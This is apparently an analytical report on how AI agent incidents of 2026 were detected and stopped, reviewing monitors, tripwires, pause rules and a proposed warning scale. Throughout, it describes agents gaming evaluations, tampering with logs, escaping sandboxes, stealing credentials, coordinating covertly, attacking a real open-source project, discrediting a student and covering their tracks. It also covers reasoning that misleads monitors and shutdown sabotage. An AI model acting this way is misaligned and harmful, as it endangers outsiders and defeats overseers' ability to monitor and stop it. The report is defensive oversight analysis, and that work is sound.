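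This is useful for monitoring because it changes the base rate. A team with too little time to inspect every run could have looked first at long runs on tasks that nobody had solved. Those tasks made up less than a quarter of the test but accounted for nearly all of the discussion. OpenAI would have needed only a list of scores from earlier attempts, not a new monitor. But the figures count tasks, not agents, so they do not show what share of the misbehaving agents this search would have caught. The search also would not have helped in May, when the agents were doing other work.

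The agents' records were unusually good evidence. METR found that agents needed at most four hours to develop a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, partly by tampering with logs. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors received. The models also wrote openly about their deceptions in their chain of thought, so a reviewer who had read those records in June would have found the plans in plain language.

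### Whether the new monitor would have caught it

A chain-of-thought monitor is a program that reads a model's written reasoning and actions and flags suspect behavior. OpenAI had run one for months before the incident, mainly on agents its employees used for coding. It has since extended the monitoring to training and testing, where the incident began. The company says that if the current system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

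If the breach began with the first leak of data on July 11, the page would have come before 4:38 a.m. on July 10. The agents found the 14 credentials about five hours after that, so pausing them promptly could have prevented it. OpenAI does not identify the behavior that would have triggered the page, but the agents had been back on the internet for two days by then, so there was plenty of behavior to flag.

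The claim is plausible, since the models described their plans openly, but it is weak evidence of how the monitor will perform next time. OpenAI revised the monitor after the incident, when its staff knew what agents had done and how they had written about it. The company acknowledges that hindsight made it better at finding this kind of behavior in its reviews of old records. A fair test would use events that the monitor's designers had never seen. Even then, one success would prove little, because a monitor that misses half of all events would have an even chance of catching that one.

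The monitor's usefulness also depends on how often it would have paged staff about other runs in the same weeks. A monitor that flagged every cybersecurity test would have caught this event too, but staff would soon have ignored it. OpenAI also says that the filters it applies to customers' requests would have flagged the high-risk work in ExploitGym as unsafe. But ExploitGym's tasks involve writing attack programs, so those filters would presumably flag many runs in which the agents behaved properly, and flagging the work as dangerous would not help anyone recognize an escape.

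*OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reported in March, before the incident, that the coding monitor had examined tens of millions of agent runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations, or seven a day, set off alerts of moderate severity, which a person had to review. None reached the highest level. If the total was only ten million runs, the monitor flagged about 0.01% of them as moderately severe. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of normal runs, like the one in the first base-rate example, would have produced about 100,000 false alarms over those ten million runs.

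A small team could probably handle this many alerts. The figures do not give a false-alarm rate, because many of the alerts came from deliberate tests of the system and the rest are not divided into real problems and mistakes. They are even less informative about missed problems. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many the monitor missed in real use, IT Brief UK reported. The absence of top-level alerts was also limited reassurance, because the monitor was mostly watching coding agents, while the agents that later caused the trouble were in training and testing.

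OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on October 29, 2026, describes a system with several layers. Probes of the model's internal activity come first, followed by a model that reviews what the agent did, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally a response by people. If each layer passes on only the doubtful cases, such a system can keep false alarms low without a slow, resource-intensive check of every run. But an event that the first layer misses may never reach the others.

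OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and by auditing current activity inside the company. Testing on recorded incidents has the same hindsight problem as the claim about July. Simulated attacks can include behavior that has not happened yet, but only if somebody thinks of it. The audits are the most likely to find kinds of misses that nobody expected, as the tests of stored swabs did in Seattle.

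Monitoring also works only where it is switched on and cannot be evaded. Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that outside reviewers found gaps in OpenAI's system as it stood on July 21. The expanded monitoring requires about a fifth more computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

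Decoys may be a more accurate alarm. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems. A typical one is a fake password that no legitimate task requires, so even a single use is strong evidence that an agent has gone looking for things it should not have. The July agents collected credentials wherever they found them and would probably have taken a fake one too.

### The 30-minute rule

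An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On June 27, staff received an alert, understood much of what the agents were doing and let the run continue. OpenAI's new rule addresses when to pause. When the monitor finds concerning activity, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those for crossing a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

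When staff are unsure, this rule stops a run unless somebody can make the case for continuing it, whereas the June run continued because nobody made a strong enough case for stopping it. Staff no longer have to estimate the probability of an event, which they would do badly in half an hour. The rule also fits the earlier calculation for pausing a run, because staff who still cannot rule out a real event after investigating a flag for 30 minutes would seldom put its probability below the 0.5% threshold.

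The deadline is short enough for an event like the one in July. If the same rule had applied to the alert of 12:03 p.m. on July 19, staff would have had to pause the test by 12:33. The agents read the 956 secrets more than two hours later, at about 2:43 p.m. At Hugging Face, they took almost 13 hours to go from running commands on one machine to administrator-level control over several groups of machines. An hour for notification and decision would have been fast enough in both cases, though a more capable model may act faster.

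The staff time also looks manageable. If each of the 1,000 moderate alerts in the March figures had taken the full 30 minutes, together they would have taken 500 hours over five months, or a little over three hours a day. Only the most severe alerts will page anyone, but the monitor now covers far more activity than it did then. The pauses will cost more than the staff time if they hold up large training runs.

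The rule's effect depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. The responders of June 27 could have dismissed the port sweep as one because it came from a known cybersecurity test, and the rule would then have changed nothing. To work in such a case, the rule has to require proof that the agents stayed within their limits. The responders could not have given that proof, because they had already found the message board.

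Severity matters as well, because a flag that pages no one does not start a response. OpenAI is still writing the severity criteria, which are meant to cover attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents. The May 12 note was unauthorized coordination, but it was also a polite request for a missing file, so a monitor might reasonably have rated it as minor. OpenAI observes that agents' behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. Its new protocol is meant to specify which teams must take part in a response and who can order a pause. It is also meant to specify who must approve a restart, the rule that would have mattered most on July 7.

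Staff also need to be able to carry out a pause. The 1,200 or so agents on the message board were working in separate sandboxes, so stopping the one run that set off an alert would have left the others running. In July, OpenAI had no tools to halt every run of a given type at once, or to end a test automatically if nobody answered a page. It is now building them. Staff began stopping ExploitGym on the evening of July 19 and had blocked new runs by the next day. They did not report until July 23 that all work with the research model and closely related models had ended. They then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29.

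## At Hugging Face: detecting an attack without knowing its source

Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its own systems, and nothing there obviously led back to OpenAI. OpenAI's staff could have read the agents' written reasoning at any time, yet Hugging Face noticed the break-in about a week before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's staff stopped the break-in, but they thought somebody had launched it on purpose.

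### What the agents left behind

Hugging Face's servers automatically open the datasets that users upload, for instance to show a preview. The agents uploaded a dataset whose settings pointed to files on the server itself, so the server returned its access keys as if they were data. A filter limited which internet addresses a dataset could refer to but did not check references to local files, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents later used another flaw in the same software to run commands. They sent instructions and collected results through public services, including text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself. Traffic to these services rarely sets off an alarm because they have good reputations.

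Agents had left traces on the platform even earlier. On May 13, an agent in an OpenAI training run searched Hugging Face for a missing file, using a user's access token that was already exposed online. On May 26, other agents used six such tokens to create a repository, and one agent set up a small program to relay web traffic. OpenAI found no evidence of a connection with the July break-in. An agent with a valid token would have looked to Hugging Face like the customer who owned it, and customers routinely create repositories.

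On July 27, Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a detailed timeline of the July attack. Its summary describes about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. Schneier (2026) reprints the summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, and noze gives the numbers by day.

| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
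|---|---|---|
| Thursday, July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox, setting up channels for commands |
| Friday, July 10 | 1,135 | Looking for a way in |
| Saturday, July 11 | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face's servers and spreading |
| Sunday, July 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday, July 13 | 1,130 | Taking data, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

Hugging Face's staff could not see most of this as it happened. The agents worked from outside the company, in a code-testing program that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open to the public. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that program and matched them with its own records. The total is therefore a minimum, based on what investigators could reconstruct afterward, which is much more than anyone could have read on the Saturday.

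### How software noticed the intrusion

A large online service records far more security data than people can read. Hugging Face uses software to look for anomalies in this data and a language model to sort signs of real trouble from everyday noise. The company detected the agents' break-in by correlating several signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. Some signals came from software that monitors programs as they run, and others from a system that collects logs across the company.

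Combining weak signals can greatly reduce false alarms, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, and each of three kinds of odd event happens innocently on 1% of them in any given hour. An alarm for just one kind would produce 240 false alarms a day. If the three are independent, all of them will occur innocently on the same machine in the same hour only once in a million machine-hours, or about once every six weeks. As with the signs of war in 1973, the benefit shrinks if one innocent cause, such as a faulty software update, can produce all three.

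In a passage from *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quoted by skybrian, the company describes the successful path as hidden among thousands of failed attempts. This made it harder to work out what the agents had achieved, but each failed attempt was also another chance to notice them. An intruder who makes many attempts may therefore be easier to detect than one who makes a few careful ones.

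This single success does not reveal how many intrusions the language model would miss, or how many harmless events it rates as serious.

### The weekend delay

The software detected the attack but did not page anyone. Hatagale writes in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that it combined the signals into a coherent picture of an attack, but failed to raise the alert's severity and page the on-call staff. noze concludes from the timeline that the signals were never combined while the attack was running. Hugging Face's statement that correlation flagged the compromise supports Hatagale's account. On either reading, the alert's severity was set too low.

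The dates suggest that Hugging Face lost most of a weekend this way. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The last recorded action came on Monday, July 13, after the security team had cut off network access, so Hugging Face would have detected the attack on about Saturday, July 11. But on Thursday, July 16, it wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday or perhaps Sunday. Both accounts can be right if the software flagged the attack on Saturday and people started working on it a day or two later.

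By late Saturday, a single stolen credential had given the agents administrator rights on several groups of machines. OpenAI later reported that on Sunday the agents downloaded private files, including one of 731 megabytes, from CyberGym, a security test related to ExploitGym. About 29% of the recovered actions date from Sunday and Monday, and a prompt response on Saturday could have prevented many of them.

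A false alarm would have taken up a few hours of somebody's weekend, so even a small chance of a real attack would have justified a page. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This prevents weekend delays only if the software rates the signal correctly, which it failed to do in July.

### How the company recognized an AI agent

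By July 16, Hugging Face had concluded that an AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. Earlier attackers had used AI for parts of the job, such as writing code or phishing emails, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Hugging Face based its conclusion on several features:

- The intruder took many thousands of separate actions.
- The actions came from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes.
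- The channels for commands moved by themselves from one public service to another.
- The software appeared to be built on a framework for automated security research.

The attack methods were little help in identifying the source. An expert panel at SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, concluded that none of them was new. Speed is better evidence, but only when combined with other evidence. On July 11 the agents averaged one action every 11 seconds for 24 hours. One person could not keep up that pace, but an ordinary attack program can go much faster.

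Such programs usually follow a script, but this intruder kept changing its approach. It switched channels when one was blocked, returned to earlier leads and rebuilt its tools in each new sandbox. One person could improvise like that, but not as quickly. A large team working in shifts might have been able to improvise that quickly, so the evidence for an AI agent was strong but not conclusive.

Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the agent. It suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an openly available model without restrictions. In fact, the agent came from OpenAI, which was testing its own models with some safeguards turned off. Both of Hugging Face's explanations assumed that an attacker had chosen to use AI against it. The company reported the incident to law enforcement and compared it to the "agentic attacker" that the security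 industry had been predicting.

An agent can choose every step itself and still be pursuing a goal that a criminal gave it. Hugging Face's evidence was mostly about the agent's steps, so calling the agent autonomous did not settle whether anyone was directing it.

Two oddities in the intruder's behavior might have suggested a test. Thomas Wolf, one of Hugging Face's founders, told the Journal that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets and not looking for anything a human attacker could sell. The Hugging Face engineer Adrien Carreira also pointed out to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, that the agents made every destructive request to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. But a spy interested in security research might have done the same.

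Even the July 27 timeline, which Hugging Face wrote after OpenAI came forward, describes a single agent that repeatedly restarted and carried on. METR later established that many agents had coordinated the attack through their message board. Hugging Face could not see the board because it was on OpenAI's server.

### Why commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to read the logs and work out what the intruder had done. It first tried leading commercial models, which it later identified as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. They refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards didn't distinguish between analyzing an attack and launching one.

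The safeguards had trouble telling an attacker from someone cleaning up after an attack, because requests from either can contain the same attack code. Reading a request more closely may not help much, but knowing who sent it does. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a program that gives trusted defenders wider access, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The agents had split, scrambled and compressed much of their data, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, according to noze. The team used GLM-5.2 to work out the scrambling method and recovered the rest. Recovering them was important for ending the attack because an intruder can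 return with any stolen key that nobody has replaced.

The refusals did not delay detection, since the company was already analyzing a known break-in. Hugging Face reports that AI did in hours what would usually take days, so it probably lost little time overall. A company that could not run a large model itself might have been stuck. Hugging Face advises others to test a large model they can run themselves before they need it, and says it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

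### How the two companies identified the source

OpenAI's inquiry as a customer on July 17 did not reveal the source. Hugging Face's public statement the day before had not listed the addresses or accounts that the intruder used, so OpenAI could not check them against its own records. One good reason to keep such details out of a public statement is that attackers often work through hijacked machines, as these agents did, so naming a server's owner may mean accusing another victim. The companies could have compared the details privately, if Hugging Face had found them by then.

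On July 20, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, and a comparison found three matches: two stolen credentials, the hostname (the network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server, and the agents' account on an outside storage service. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in public, where another attacker could have found them too, and the password or key for the storage account had also been exposed. The hostname was stronger evidence because the server belonged to OpenAI's internal research systems, but it could also have meant that a hacker had broken into OpenAI and was using its server as a base. OpenAI's records of its own tests were needed to show that its agents had carried out the attack.

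Hugging Face therefore went a week after the attack without knowing its source, and for four days of that week the public knew about the attack. A wrong guess about the source could have had serious consequences. Schneier observed that if a Chinese company's model had done the same thing, it would have caused an international crisis.

### What only the developer could confirm

People came to understand the event in stages, and each stage required different evidence.

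| What people understood | Evidence | Date in July |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had broken into Hugging Face | Correlated signals in its security data | By the 13th, and probably the 11th for the software |
| The intruder was an AI agent | The pace and pattern of its actions | By the 16th |
| The agent was acting outside its developer's limits | OpenAI's records of its own tests | The 20th |

Better detection would have let Hugging Face discover the attack sooner, but it could not have shown that the attack was a loss of control. Whether it was depends on what the system's operators had authorized and whether they could stop it, which a victim cannot see. If a criminal group had given an agent the same goal, it might have left almost identical logs.

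Hugging Face did not need to know any of this to protect itself, because cutting off network access worked. But Hugging Face could only remove the agents from its own systems, and OpenAI's tests kept running for another six days.

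## Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute found by looking back

Hugging Face could at least tell that somebody had broken in, but in most of the other AI incidents of summer 2026, no victim is known to have raised an alarm. The organizations running the models usually learned what had happened from their own records, sometimes months later.

| Case | Began (2026) | Discovered | Made public | How it came to light |
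|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into three organizations | April | July 23–24 | July 30 | Search of past tests, begun two days after OpenAI's announcement |
| An earlier Claude model breaks into a fourth organization | January | August | September 9 | Gathering records for an outside review |
| A Claude model sends a false tip to police | July 18 | September 28 | October 9 | Anthropic's own records |
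| Agents target real people in a UK government test | July 25 | July 28 | August 4 | Alert about unusual network traffic |
| A Meta model breaks into another company | Not public | By early August | Early August | Unclear |

Meta's case is the least documented. Like Anthropic's four break-ins, it involved a test by the outside company Irregular. Anthropic's July 30 disclosure gave Irregular's other clients a reason to check their own tests, which may be how Meta's case came out.

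### The UK test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. For the July test, AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models stayed within the test in all 44 of their runs.

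In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that the target will later use. The agent researched the maintainers of a real open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing website, proposed a change to the project, and created several fake accounts to press one maintainer to accept it. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the change would install malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent then used one of its fake accounts to try to discredit him. It also edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change.

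AISI's staff learned of this on the morning of July 28 because their security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The team running the test began reading the agent's records within minutes, found the malicious change, and ended every run within an hour of the alert.

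People looked three days after the first unsanctioned action, but they then understood the problem far faster than OpenAI's staff had. The evidence was also clearer, because a port sweep is routine in a cybersecurity test, while an agent meant to attack a simulated network has no legitimate reason to send malware to a stranger's project.

The alert was partly luck. AISI had general monitoring for suspicious traffic but nothing designed to watch the agents as they worked, so an agent that attacked the same project without using Tor might have continued for longer. After the alert, AISI reviewed all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading to find out what else had happened.

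That review also showed that a run could affect later runs after it ended. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, an agent deliberately posted its own GitHub login details where other agents could find them. Later agents found and used what earlier ones had left, so the nine Mythos 5 runs are not nine independent pieces of evidence.

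AISI had some warning before the first unsanctioned action in its test, on July 25. On July 21, the day OpenAI announced its agents' role at Hugging Face, AISI published that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Two days later Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations, although it did not publish the reason until July 30. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

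### Searching hundreds of millions of transcripts

Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, found three of the company's four break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on an AI agent to do the search so that it could disclose quickly, and the agent overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling records for METR to review. Without that outside review, they might not have noticed the gap.

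The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million (1.9%). Claude reviewed those because there were too many for people to read. At a minute each, they would have taken one person about 77 working years. The review found the same four break-ins and no others as serious.

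The search found all four known cases, so it is unlikely to be very poor, but it could still miss a quarter of all break-ins. A search that catches half of all break-ins would find all four about 6% of the time, and one that catches three-quarters would do so 32% of the time. The four may also have been easier to find than others, because Anthropic had already found them once and knew what they looked like.

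A reviewer that reads a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. The Next Web reported that in one of the four cases, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, an analysis for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behavior in that case. Mythos 5 had wrongly reasoned that its actions were acceptable, and the monitor would have taken that reasoning as a justification.

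OpenAI's agents had described their cheating openly, so their written reasoning was good evidence. A model that first concludes that its target is imaginary leaves a much less incriminating record. AISI's alert about Tor avoided this weakness because it depended only on where the data went. Anthropic has since added an alarm that partly works the same way. Anthropic says that when a model unexpectedly gets internet access or tries to escape a test, a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This alarm could have helped in all four break-ins, because nobody had meant the models to be online. Internet access would not have been a useful warning sign in the UK test, because AISI had allowed it.

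Reviews also depend on intact records. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the UK agent edited its own public posts after people challenged it, and suggests that organizations keep independent logs that an agent cannot change. AISI had its own transcripts, but an investigator who saw only the GitHub page afterward might have found an innocent-looking exchange.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

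On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four more kinds of behavior. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state or local government agencies.

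At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene. The model had been making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then performing them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

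Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and took another nine days to tell the police. The police department called the delay "unacceptable". A faster notification procedure could have shortened it by at most nine days, because the rest of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip.

Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A monitor that checked the model's actions against that list could easily have failed to flag the tip, though anyone who read it would have seen the problem.

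The September search had found nothing else as serious as the break-ins. The tip does not contradict that, because Anthropic considers the tip much less severe. But when Anthropic published the search result, more than seven weeks after Claude sent the tip, it still did not know about the tip. Either the search did not cover the transcript, or it did and nobody noticed the tip in a review aimed at break-ins. A search of old records mostly finds the kinds of behavior its designers had in mind.

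### Who met the behavior first

In the UK test, Demir or the maintainer was probably the first person to recognize that something was wrong. The agent was still running when it tried to discredit Demir, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of its alert, so the warning on GitHub most likely came before AISI's staff knew of the problem.

Demir sensibly reported the code as malware. To report it as an AI incident, he would have needed to suspect that an AI agent was behind the account and know whom to tell. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* covers the case, and the public can submit reports to the database, but it is an archive and cannot stop a test. GitHub was better placed to act. When AISI contacted it, GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its rules and helped remove what they had left behind, but AISI had already ended the runs by then.

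Outsiders were the first to notice two of the summer's incidents, at Hugging Face and on GitHub, and both times they treated the activity as an ordinary attack. In the others, outsiders had contact with the AI system but did not recognize the incident. The two organizations that Anthropic reached about its first three break-ins had detected nothing. The police website marked Claude's tip as spam, for reasons the department has not explained, and homicide investigators never received it. Meta's incident in March differed because the agent's bad advice exposed data inside Meta, where staff could deal with both the agent and the damage.

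A reporting line for AI incidents would have helped few of these people, because they either noticed nothing or saw no sign that AI was involved. Demir's warning could have reached AISI sooner only if GitHub had linked the accounts to a test, or if AISI had been monitoring what its agents posted.

### How much minor incidents tell us

None of these episodes did serious damage, as far as anyone knows. Anthropic described the impact of its October cases as minimal, and AISI found no real-world harm from its test. Each would count as a "deviation" on Stix and colleagues' scale. The UK episode arguably was not a loss of control, since AISI stopped it within an hour of noticing.

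There is a good case for treating these incidents as ordinary test failures. Before the four break-ins at Anthropic, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe they could not solve the task within its limits. Both organizations had turned off safeguards that customers' versions have. If these conditions caused the behavior, better tests should end it. Anthropic's first response to the UK case, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), was also about how to "safely evaluate"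 capable agents.

Anthropic gave further reasons for treating its own four break-ins as limited. Claude kept to its assigned exercise, sometimes tried to stop, never coordinated with other agents and never tried to hide what it had done. The last two points offer little general reassurance, because in the UK case agents shared accounts and one covered its tracks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organizations. Faulty prompts explain only part of the misbehavior, since agents in some runs had the instructions they needed and still misbehaved. The lack of harm was partly due to the people who encountered the agent. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

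Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had understood that its targets were real. They returned the model to the moment before it submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, an agent works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added facts to that summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue with simulated tools.

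When given about four such facts, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. When given 16, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the models were asked a simpler question, whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

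The model's excuses resemble the explanations the Israeli analysts gave in 1973. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it does not help distinguish a human maintainer from an AI one. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

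These results are strong evidence against mistaken belief as a full explanation, but they have limits. The experiment began after the model had already planned the attack, so it shows how hard the model was to stop but gives little evidence of how often it would start. The surroundings were also simulated, which some models can recognize, and the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out for that reason. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, perhaps partly because it suspected it was being tested, which makes its good record less reassuring. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehavior as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

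It is harder to say how often such behavior occurs. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its AISI runs, whereas break-ins occurred in about 1 in 23,500 of the test runs that Anthropic first searched. These rates are not directly comparable, because AISI counted any unsanctioned action on one pair of difficult challenges with internet access, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins across a much wider range of tests. Neither figure predicts what the models will do in ordinary use, where Anthropic thinks behavior like that in its break-ins is unlikely.

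So these episodes are weak evidence about how much damage AI systems will do, but better evidence about whether anyone would notice. The false tip had trivial effects, and it went unnoticed in Anthropic's records for ten weeks. A more harmful message from the same model could have gone unnoticed for just as long unless a victim complained. Anthropic's October cases were minor, but it briefed the White House on those that involved government websites and notified each agency.

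## A proposed warning scale for AI, tested on the events of 2026

In 2026, companies judged for themselves how serious each incident was and whom to tell. Five months before the July break-in, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had proposed a common scale for these judgments, based on the indications and warning method from military intelligence. We can test the scale on the events of that summer.

The work began after a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology noticed in April 2025 that AI researchers were discussing loss of control in detail while policymakers had little idea what it was. By October the institute had held four closed meetings with AI companies, safety researchers, academics and policy experts. It also interviewed researchers and engineers and ran two crisis exercises. The scale rests on expert opinion and published cases, and nobody had calibrated it on past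 loss-of-control events.

The seven indicators are all behaviors of AI systems, and an indication of one can come from a laboratory or from real use.

| Indicator | What it covers | An observed example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate | Claude 3 Opus overwrote new standing instructions to keep its earlier goals |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people, or working with other AI systems to get around controls | Models learned to target susceptible users, even if only 2% of users were susceptible, and behaved well with the rest |
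| Deception | Creating false beliefs in people | GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a test that screens out robots, and claimed to have poor eyesight |
| Self-preserving behavior | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Obtaining access, data or human help beyond set limits | No case has this label |
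| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursuing a wrong goal that training did not expose | A game-playing agent trained with a coin always at the right-hand end ran there even after the coin had moved |
| Model and behavior drift | Gradually losing safe behavior in use | A study of ChatGPT, which the authors take as evidence that safety training can wear off |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven have already appeared, although they label none of their cases as unauthorized resource acquisition. The GPT-4 case arguably fits, because the definition includes recruiting human help through manipulation. On the day the framework came out, Tkeshelashvili (2026) wrote more cautiously in *Something Mysterious Is Happening* that "some of them" had appeared.

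### The levels

The scale runs from a baseline of 0 to 5.

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in production, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; behavior that is becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
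| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems that operate outside their limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective and harm at scale; a system that has pursued misaligned aims on its own, with effects cascading across connected systems |

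The proposal takes no position on which level applied in February 2026. Its own evidence rules out the lowest two levels, because the coding assistant that deleted a database in 2025 was in real use. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili says some of the behaviors were appearing in production and people often dismissed them as "glitches".

The deleted database is also hard to place on the scale. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found three indicators in that case: deception, self-preserving behavior and scheming. The assistant concealed what it had done, and the harm was measurable. But the criteria for each level are separated by semicolons and an "and/or", so it is unclear whether a level requires one of them or all of them. If one is enough, a single coding assistant had put the world at Level 4. If all are required, the incidents would also have to be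 widespread, and the case stays at Level 2. In the Q&A, Verma explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the problem. That would put the case below Level 4, since the database could be restored after all.

### What makes an indicator useful

Staff on duty at an AI company need warning signs that appear while they can still act, such as an unexplained administrator account. According to OpenAI, agents created their first administrator account on the shared file server at 20:28 UTC on June 26. Responders found an unauthorized account almost exactly nine days later, on July 5, while they were repairing the server. Goal misgeneralization, by contrast, may become visible only when a system fails in a situation its training did not cover, and that failure may be the loss-of-control event itself.

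Someone also has to be responsible for watching for each sign. The institute's framework does not assign its indicators to anyone inside an AI company. OpenAI reports no alert about the new account during those nine days. An automated hourly check of the server's administrators against an approved list would have raised one that evening.

The best warning signs rarely appear when nothing is wrong. Engineers create administrator accounts all the time, so a new one is weak evidence by itself. An account that no engineer remembers creating is much less common, so it is stronger evidence.

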